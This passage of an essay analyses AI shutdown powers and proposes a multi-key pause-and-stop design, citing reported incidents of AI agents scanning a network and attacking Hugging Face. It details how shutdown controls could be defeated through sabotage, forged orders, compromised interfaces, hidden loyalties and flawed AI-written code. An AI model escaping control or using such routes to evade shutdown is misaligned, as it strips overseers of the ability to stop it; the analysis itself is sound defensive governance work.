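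The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal systems for AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. Companies would have to develop procedures for containing and shutting down their models, independent organisations would verify them, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

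The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This leaves the first response to the company, whose engineers know the system best and can usually act first. But a company can delay without refusing, for example by asking for the evidence, then for a meeting, and then for a written legal basis. A law could treat a company as having refused if it has not acted within a set number of hours.

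The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline could have mattered at OpenAI, whose monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network on 27 June 2026. If that scan had counted as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 29 June, 12 days before the attack began. An official reading OpenAI's incident report might also have judged the scan tolerable, as OpenAI's staff did, but would not have worked for the company running the test.

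Independent verifiers can also be compromised. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's agents, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they are invited back. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and recommends that it license them and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. It also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That may be the most useful proposal against quiet sabotage, because a colleague is more likely than an inspector to notice that somebody has disconnected a shutdown control, but a contractor who fears losing the job might not report it without protection.

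Newsom's order gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verifiers. If legislators required a verified switch early that year, companies might wait months before anyone was licensed to check it.

Policy specialists reacted favourably, although the governor's office chose which comments to publish. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice on how emergency powers should work. He noted that the report left the legislature to decide who pays and selects the verifiers, as quoted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law after he takes office in January. The recommendations do not yet bind anyone, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

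### A judge, a button and a floor

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The government would have to show a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

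Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of dictating an acceptable number of deaths. Anthropic's threshold is five times as high as Lieu's for deaths and ten times as high for damage, but Lieu's figures refer to harm that has already happened, while Anthropic's refer to harm about to happen. Anthropic's test would be less precise in practice than its numbers suggest, because a judge would have to decide from a forecast whether a running system was likely to kill 50 people or 40.

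The court is the more important difference. It would act as a second key-holder, and the president cannot fire a federal judge as he or she can a cabinet secretary. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an official and a judge each miss a legitimate case 10 per cent of the time and approve a false one 1 per cent of the time, independently. Requiring both to agree beforehand cuts the chance of a false stop from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but raises the chance of a failure to stop from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Getting both approvals also takes time, and agents like those that attacked Hugging Face can spread within hours.

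The official's order could instead take effect immediately and lapse within a few days unless a judge confirmed it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can similarly authorise a wiretap immediately in an emergency but must apply to a judge within seven days. With the same error rates, nearly all the false stops would end within days, but the judge would still let a tenth of the systems that officials had rightly stopped restart. Those systems would have been off for several days, during which investigators could collect evidence and present it to the judge.

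Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that the person who supervises a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. One overseer can therefore stop the system without anyone else's approval. The article is stricter about acting on some of a system's output. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 does not address an overseer who is corrupt, and its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

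The table compares the four most detailed approaches.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act (draft, July 2026) | California recommendations (November 2026) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company first, then the state | The person overseeing the system |
| Grounds | Conditions the developer has written down | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency the company refuses to contain | The overseer's judgement |
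| Protection against a false stop | Developer considers the effect on critical infrastructure | Proportionate action, with appeals afterwards | State acts only if the company does not | System must halt in a safe state |
| Verification | Yearly outside audit | Government check after the company confirms a stop | Continuing checks by licensed organisations | Assessment before the system goes on sale |
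| Insiders | Whistleblower protection | Company must report interference with a shutdown instruction | Whistleblower protection that includes contractors and former employees | No specific protection for the stop button |

Federal proposals were still changing in late 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 19 November, three House members published the outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and Jacobs described it as a floor that states could build on. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) points out that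 this phrase and California's "emergency" both call for judgement, and that the summaries of the two plans do not specify what evidence would be enough.

### Whether companies will stop themselves

Supporters of letting governments order a shutdown point first to the companies' conflict of interest. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The letter, signed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding standards and compulsory audits, but the same distrust also supports letting someone outside the company order a shutdown. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* adds that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The campaign group wants governments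 to be able to halt several companies at once.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence for the bill. But the attack supports mandatory monitoring and reporting more strongly than it supports a power to compel shutdowns. During the attack, federal officials would not have known which company to order to shut down, because nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. They could have halted every company whose agents might have been responsible, as ControlAI's proposal would allow, but with five suspects they would have halted four companies wrongly. Once OpenAI had traced the problem to its own agents, it shut them down without an order. A power to compel is meant for a company that knows its system is dangerous and keeps it running, which no developer has done in the known cases. Lawmakers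 may still want to prepare for one that does, since even an honest board would have reason to hesitate if a shutdown cost more than the fine.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's draft identifies the official but is vaguer about the grounds, because loss of control covers everything from a disobedient agent to a catastrophe. It is also unclear what the order would shut off, since the draft refers to "the covered entity at issue" and a model may run on several companies' platforms. Even the developer may not have a complete list of what is running, as OpenAI's forgotten checkpoint showed. An order that named the model versions and every known host would be easier to carry out, and inspectors could check each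 item.

Opponents also fear that a kill switch could itself cause a disaster, a claim the Washington Examiner makes in the title of *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The objection is strongest against a control that officials could operate directly, such as the chip licences described earlier. Under Lieu's draft, the secretary sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, so a hacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not switch anything off directly. But the hacker could send a convincing order from a real official's account, and staff who knew about the $20 million fine might obey before checking it. Congress could reduce this risk at little expense by requiring orders to carry a digital signature and staff to confirm them by calling a number agreed in advance.

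### When the leader is the compromised insider

So far, the laws and bills mostly address dangers from an AI system or from staff further down the organisation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the danger from people at the top. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company might be able to seize power without their cooperation. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey only that leader, keep the most powerful systems out of everyone else's hands, or have developers build in a hidden loyalty that survives testing.

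The argument supports a central switch when the compromised leader runs the company. An executive who was using AI to seize power would refuse to shut it down and could dismiss anyone who tried. Internal key-holders would be little help if the executive could replace them, so someone outside the company would need the legal power to stop the system and a technical way to do it that the executive did not control, such as through the cloud provider. This outside route would matter more if the system were secretly loyal to the executive, because it might then accept a shutdown order from no one else.

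If the compromised leader is in government, the same argument counts against the switch. A president could order a shutdown of systems that opponents, journalists or courts relied on, while systems loyal to the president would keep running. Under Lieu's draft, even an honest secretary could not shut down a loyal system that a government department ran for itself, because the draft covers only organisations that sell access to their AI and earn at least $500 million from it. A leader could also misuse the power by refusing to shut down an ally's dangerous system.

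In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech, as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports. The finding is evidence that officials may use a security law against an AI company they are in dispute with, and that a court can check them. Under Lieu's draft, judges would be involved only after the shutdown, and Congress would receive a report on every order, but the draft sets no deadline for it. Information that companies submitted would be exempt from public records laws. This exemption is sensible for wiring diagrams of a shutdown control, but it would also make it harder for the public to tell a justified order from a vindictive one.

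This danger would remain even if Congress passed no shutdown law, because officials can improvise without one, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. A statute with narrow grounds, an expiry date and a judge's review could restrain them more than the present law does. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls for the same purpose, or officials could use them to avoid the judge.

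The dispute over state laws also affects how much people must trust a single leader. If the federal government and California could each order a shutdown, a dangerous system would keep running only if both failed to stop it. With the error rates used above, the chance of that would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while the chance of a false stop would rise from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state laws and could leave the federal government as the only authority able to order a shutdown. The two governments answer to different voters and, at present, to rival parties, so they are more likely to judge independently than two members of one cabinet. They would be much less independent if both relied on the company's incident reports, since an executive who falsified the reports would deceive both.

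## A worked design tested against the recorded failures

The laws and bills mostly specify which official may order a shutdown, and leave companies to decide who must approve and carry out the order. This section tests one possible arrangement numerically, using invented figures for a hypothetical company.

Suppose a company serves a model from three data centres, and 200 hospitals are among its customers. Five people hold keys to the shutdown mechanism:

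- the company's head of operations
- its head of safety, who reports to the board and not to the chief executive
- the duty manager of the firm that owns the data centres
- an engineer at an independent testing organisation
- an official at a government safety agency

No organisation has more than two keys, so a corrupt chief executive who controlled both of the company's key-holders would still be one key short of the three needed.

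### Different rules for pausing, stopping and restarting

| Action | What happens | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Inference halts for 30 minutes, and the servers stay loaded | Any one holder, at most once a day each |
| Full stop | Staff at all three sites unload the model and lock the weights | Three of five holders |
| Restart after a full stop | Staff load the model again | Three of five holders, plus a check by an outside organisation that holds no key |

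A pause becomes a full stop if three holders confirm it. Otherwise it expires, unless another holder orders a further pause. If two holders are corrupt and refuse to help, the three honest ones can still keep the model paused for 90 minutes while they try to settle the matter. A malicious holder acting alone can interrupt the service for at most half an hour a day and must do so under their own name.

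The pause can have a low threshold because it undoes itself, which limits in advance the harm a mistake can do. A mistaken restart may be impossible to undo, since the system could copy itself or attack someone before anybody stops it again. With the error rates used earlier (each honest holder misses a legitimate order 10 per cent of the time and approves a false one 1 per cent of the time), a legitimate pause fails once in 1,000 times even if two holders refuse. The low threshold also makes false pauses more likely. A forged order sent to all five holders would cause a false pause about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly once every 20 months if there were one forgery a month.

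*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI companies borrow from the military's dual-control rules for nuclear weapons. Those rules also treat arming and relocking a weapon differently. The manual that accompanies the US Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) requires that a crew be able to relock a weapon at any time before launch or release, and that no two independent errors or unauthorised acts be enough to authorise or arm it. Restarting a dangerous AI system resembles arming, so three approvals are a sensible minimum. Stopping resembles relocking, but a full stop also needs three people's approval because it could deprive hospitals of a tool for days, whereas relocking a weapon inconveniences nobody.

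Hospitals should switch to a backup as soon as a pause begins. The backup could be another company's model or a paper procedure that staff have practised, but not an older version of the same model. If each hospital's switch fails one time in 100, a pause will leave an average of two of the 200 hospitals without a working backup, so the company needs a list of people to call. It also needs a notice prepared in advance, which Hawaii's officials lacked in 2018. Somebody outside the company should check what the backup is, because an insider could keep the dangerous model running and call it the backup.

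### Two traitors are tolerable in logic but not in practice

Under the 2b + 1 condition, three of five is the smallest rule that can withstand two corrupt holders, but only if the other three make no mistakes. The table shows how often mistakes by those three would cause the system to fail, and compares two ways of adding backup holders.

| Rule | Failure to stop, nobody compromised | Failure to stop, one refuses | Failure to stop, two refuse | False stop, two approve wrongly |
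|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.052 | 0.271 | 0.030 |
| Three of five, each with a deputy | 0.00001 | 0.0006 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Three of seven | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.0086 | 0.049 |

If two holders refuse, a legitimate stop needs all three honest holders to respond. The chance of that is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the stop fails about 27% of the time. The pause helps somewhat by giving time for more calls. If those calls halved the chance of missing each honest holder, the stop would still fail about 14% of the time, which is too often for an emergency control.

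Deputies help much more. In the second row, a deputy may act only when the holder has not answered for five minutes, and has no say if the holder answers "no". A corrupt holder can still block their own seat, but only by refusing openly. Adding two full key-holders instead, with the threshold still at three, prevents more failures to stop than deputies do, but only when two holders refuse. It also makes a malicious false stop more likely, since there are more honest people to fool.

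### How the internet guards its root key

A three-of-seven rule already protects the root key of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that a translation is genuine, and the whole chain of signatures depends on the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) usually brings people together four times a year to use this key, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

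Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), nobody can use the key without three of its seven holders, none of whom may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of another seven people, who must prove every year that they still have their shares of it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people at a routine signing. They include two witnesses, one person who can open the safe containing the device that stores the key, and another who can open the safe containing the holders' credentials.

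These precautions take time. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found a faulty lock on one of the safes the day before a ceremony in February 2020. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recalls that a locksmith had to drill it open, which should have taken a few hours but took two days, so the ceremony was three days late. The delay did no harm because IANA only needs to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. A similar procedure would suit restarting an AI system but would be far too slow for stopping one.

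Two months later the pandemic kept the outside holders at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four of them sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted for them. This gave the operator's own staff more than the three keys they needed for that ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) even lets staff drill open the deposit boxes on film if the holders are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. IANA accepts this because expired signatures would disrupt name lookups around the world. An AI company should not have such an override for restarts, since an insider could create the emergency that justified it. With a working backup for the hospitals, the company can wait for the real key-holders.

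### How secure the locked weights would be

A full stop includes locking the weights, but the lock can be no stronger than the company's general security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. It covers 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's firm. Level 1 keeps out amateurs and level 3 deals with criminal syndicates or insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Stix and colleagues recommend level 4 or higher by the time a company's internal AI can replace a top researcher.

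Level 5 security should plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for it. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and two vetted people must be present in the secure area at all times. Only tested and signed code may run next to the weights, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes the weights slow to copy. These measures would also make it harder to restart a system secretly after a shutdown.

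The draft does not suit the company in the example, though. It mainly concerns models that a laboratory uses for its own research, and it would have their network cut off from all outside networks. A model inside could not answer hospitals over the internet, and a key-holder outside could not send it an electronic stop order. Someone would have to carry the order in or cut the power. The task force behind the draft is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and it wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Until then, the company has to assume that a determined state might already have a copy of the weights.

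### A bribed engineer disables the stop path

If each data centre fails to carry out a stop order one time in 100, like the cloud platforms in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the three keeps running is 0.030. That is more than three times the chance that a vote of honest holders fails. The company therefore gives each site two shutdown routes. Its own engineers can unload the model through the serving software, and the data-centre firm's staff can cut the power between the backup supply and the servers. If the routes failed independently, the chance that at least one site keeps running would be 0.0003. If a tenth of each route's failures came from a shared cause, it would be about 0.003.

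If a bribed engineer disables the software route, the power route still works, provided that the engineer has no access to the electrical controls. Unannounced drills can find the damage. If the company tests one randomly chosen site each week, sabotage at a single site has about a 4 per cent chance of going undetected for eight weeks. The US Air Force manual requires any attack on a weapon's authorisation device, or bypass of it, to set off an indicator that stays on until authorised staff reset it, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence.

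The power route could still fail if the engineer had an accomplice at the other firm. An engineer who knew an order was coming could also act minutes beforehand, too late for any drill to help. Letting one holder order a pause without first calling a meeting gives the engineer less warning. The company should also examine less obvious systems that a shutdown depends on, such as the paging system and the list of servers that run the model. A US Air Force instruction (2020) similarly requires safety certification for anything whose failure could weaken an operator's ability to return a weapon to a safe state.

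### A deceived key-holder approves a false order

One deceived holder can cause a pause, but a full stop would require at least two of the other four to approve the forgery as well. The chance of that is about 0.0006 if they judge independently. Their mistakes may be linked, though, and if five per cent have a shared cause, as in the earlier example, the overall chance of a false stop per forged order rises from 0.00001 to 0.0005. The digital signature and call-back suggested earlier for government orders would block most forgeries.

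A thief who has stolen an official's signing key and also controls that official's telephone would pass both checks. An attacker can also persuade holders that a genuine order is forged. The threshold does not help in that case, and the honest holders need a quick way to ask the sender in person.

### The network splits

If a cable failure cuts off one data centre and two of the key-holders, the remaining three can still order a full stop, but only if all three respond. The attempt therefore fails 27.1 per cent of the time, the same as if the missing two had refused. The order also has to reach the isolated site. The company can solve this with permission-to-run, in which each site receives a signed message every minute and pauses if 15 in a row fail to arrive. Occasional lost messages then do no harm, but a long network failure would move the hospitals to their backup even if nothing else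 were wrong.

Requiring three of five holders has an advantage over requiring three of seven, because any two groups of three drawn from five people share at least one member. The two sides of a split network therefore cannot approve contradictory orders unless somebody votes for both. Among seven people, one group of three could approve a stop while the other four approved a restart. A company with seven holders should require five for a restart, which guarantees an overlap.

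The root key shows how pressure to keep a service running can weaken permission-to-run. Its signatures expire, and Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony in the spring of 2020, checks on website names would have started to fail that July. IANA planned to produce nine months of signatures in one session. That was sensible for a service everyone wanted to keep running, but an AI company that issued months of permissions in advance would lose the ability to stop an isolated site by withholding new ones. Even with the 15-minute limit, a dangerous system can run for up to 15 minutes after permissions stop, and whoever controls the service that sends them can keep it running.

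### One interface misleads everyone

At Bybit, attackers deceived every signer by altering one web page. Whoever controls an interface effectively holds the keys of everyone who relies on it, so the company can treat the interface like a corrupt insider. Under a three-of-five rule, no more than two holders may share an interface, so five holders need at least three interfaces, from different suppliers.

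As another check in root-key ceremonies, a representative of the organisation requesting the signatures, known to the people in the room, can read out a hash of the file in person or over a loudspeaker. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, so it no longer matches if somebody has altered the file. AI key-holders could read out the hash of an order to one another before approving it. A match proves that they all have the same order, but not that the order does what the screen describes, so at least one of them has to decode it with separate software.

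The holders could still be wrong about the facts if all five rely on the company's own incident report, so the independent tester should have direct access to the logs.

### An AI agent has written the code

An AI agent that wrote part of the shutdown mechanism could have left a flaw in it, by accident or on purpose. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting how much critical code an internal AI system may write on its own, and strictly reviewing that code before use. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as a form of insider threat, but the first version of their standard has no measures specifically against it. The rule that code must be tested and signed before it runs would help only if the testers found the flaw.

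The Air Force's rules on independence are a good model for the review. An organisation that does an independent analysis for the Air Force's safety centre cannot have direct responsibility for designing, producing, maintaining or operating the item. An AI company should also exclude the model that wrote the code. If each reviewer misses one planted flaw in five, two independent reviewers will both miss about one in 25, but two copies of the same model might miss the same one in five.

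The company can make the code that counts votes and sends the order easier to review by keeping it short enough for people to read in full. The power switch should work without this code. The remaining risk is a flaw that activates only during a real shutdown, for example when the order names a particular model. Drill orders should therefore look exactly like real ones to the software.

### What unannounced drills can measure

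RAND advises AI companies to have outsiders simulate attacks on them, and the Air Force uses spot inspections in its nuclear units. The example company could hold a drill each month at an unpredictable hour and send a forged order in a different week. If holders approved the forged order, they would cause a real pause. That is acceptable if the hospitals' backup works, and letting the pause happen avoids giving the organisers a secret way to cancel pauses.

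Even a year of drills gives only a rough estimate. Five holders would receive 60 calls between them. If they missed six, the best estimate of q would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 20 per cent. The chance that a stop fails with two traitors would then be between 11 and 49 per cent. If nobody approved any of the 12 forgeries, p could still be almost 5 per cent. These ranges assume that the holders are equally reliable and err independently. The drills would be more useful for finding a holder who never answers at night, or a site where the switch does not work.

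Too many forgeries could make holders doubt a real order. Drilling one site at a time also misses faults that appear only when all three stop together, so the company needs an occasional full rehearsal, announced to the hospitals but not to the operations staff.

### What it costs, and whether it is too slow

Keeping someone awake in one seat around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Five seats would need 25. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises from 5 per cent with five people to 22 per cent with 25. A traitor on the rota controls a seat only during their shift, but can choose when to act. Having people on call instead is cheaper and needs fewer people, but more calls are missed.

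The most serious objection is that added procedure delays an urgent stop. Thiergart and colleagues repeat a warning from NIST, the American standards agency, that organisations should consider the risks of dual authorisation when safety depends on an immediate response. The US Air Force's nuclear instruction *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), which the service replaced in 2020, let people break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatened people or a weapon's security.

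The one-person pause addresses much of the objection, because nobody has to wait for a second approval before halting the model. OpenAI's experience also suggests that voting is not the main source of delay. Its staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July 2026, and OpenAI's account attributes none of that time to collecting approvals. But the pause expires after an hour, so if two holders are corrupt and one honest holder is on a long flight without a deputy, a dangerous system will start running again.

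The company could instead let a pause continue until three holders vote to lift it, much as a Minuteman launch command went ahead unless another crew cancelled it. With two corrupt holders, the chance of failing to keep a dangerous system off would fall from 27.1 per cent to about 3 per cent, since the corrupt pair would have to fool an honest holder into voting to lift the pause. However, a malicious pause would have a 27.1 per cent chance of remaining in force, because all three honest holders would have to vote to lift it. The lasting pause is clearly better for a research model with no customers, but for a service that hospitals use, it is better only if their backup can last until the holders respond.
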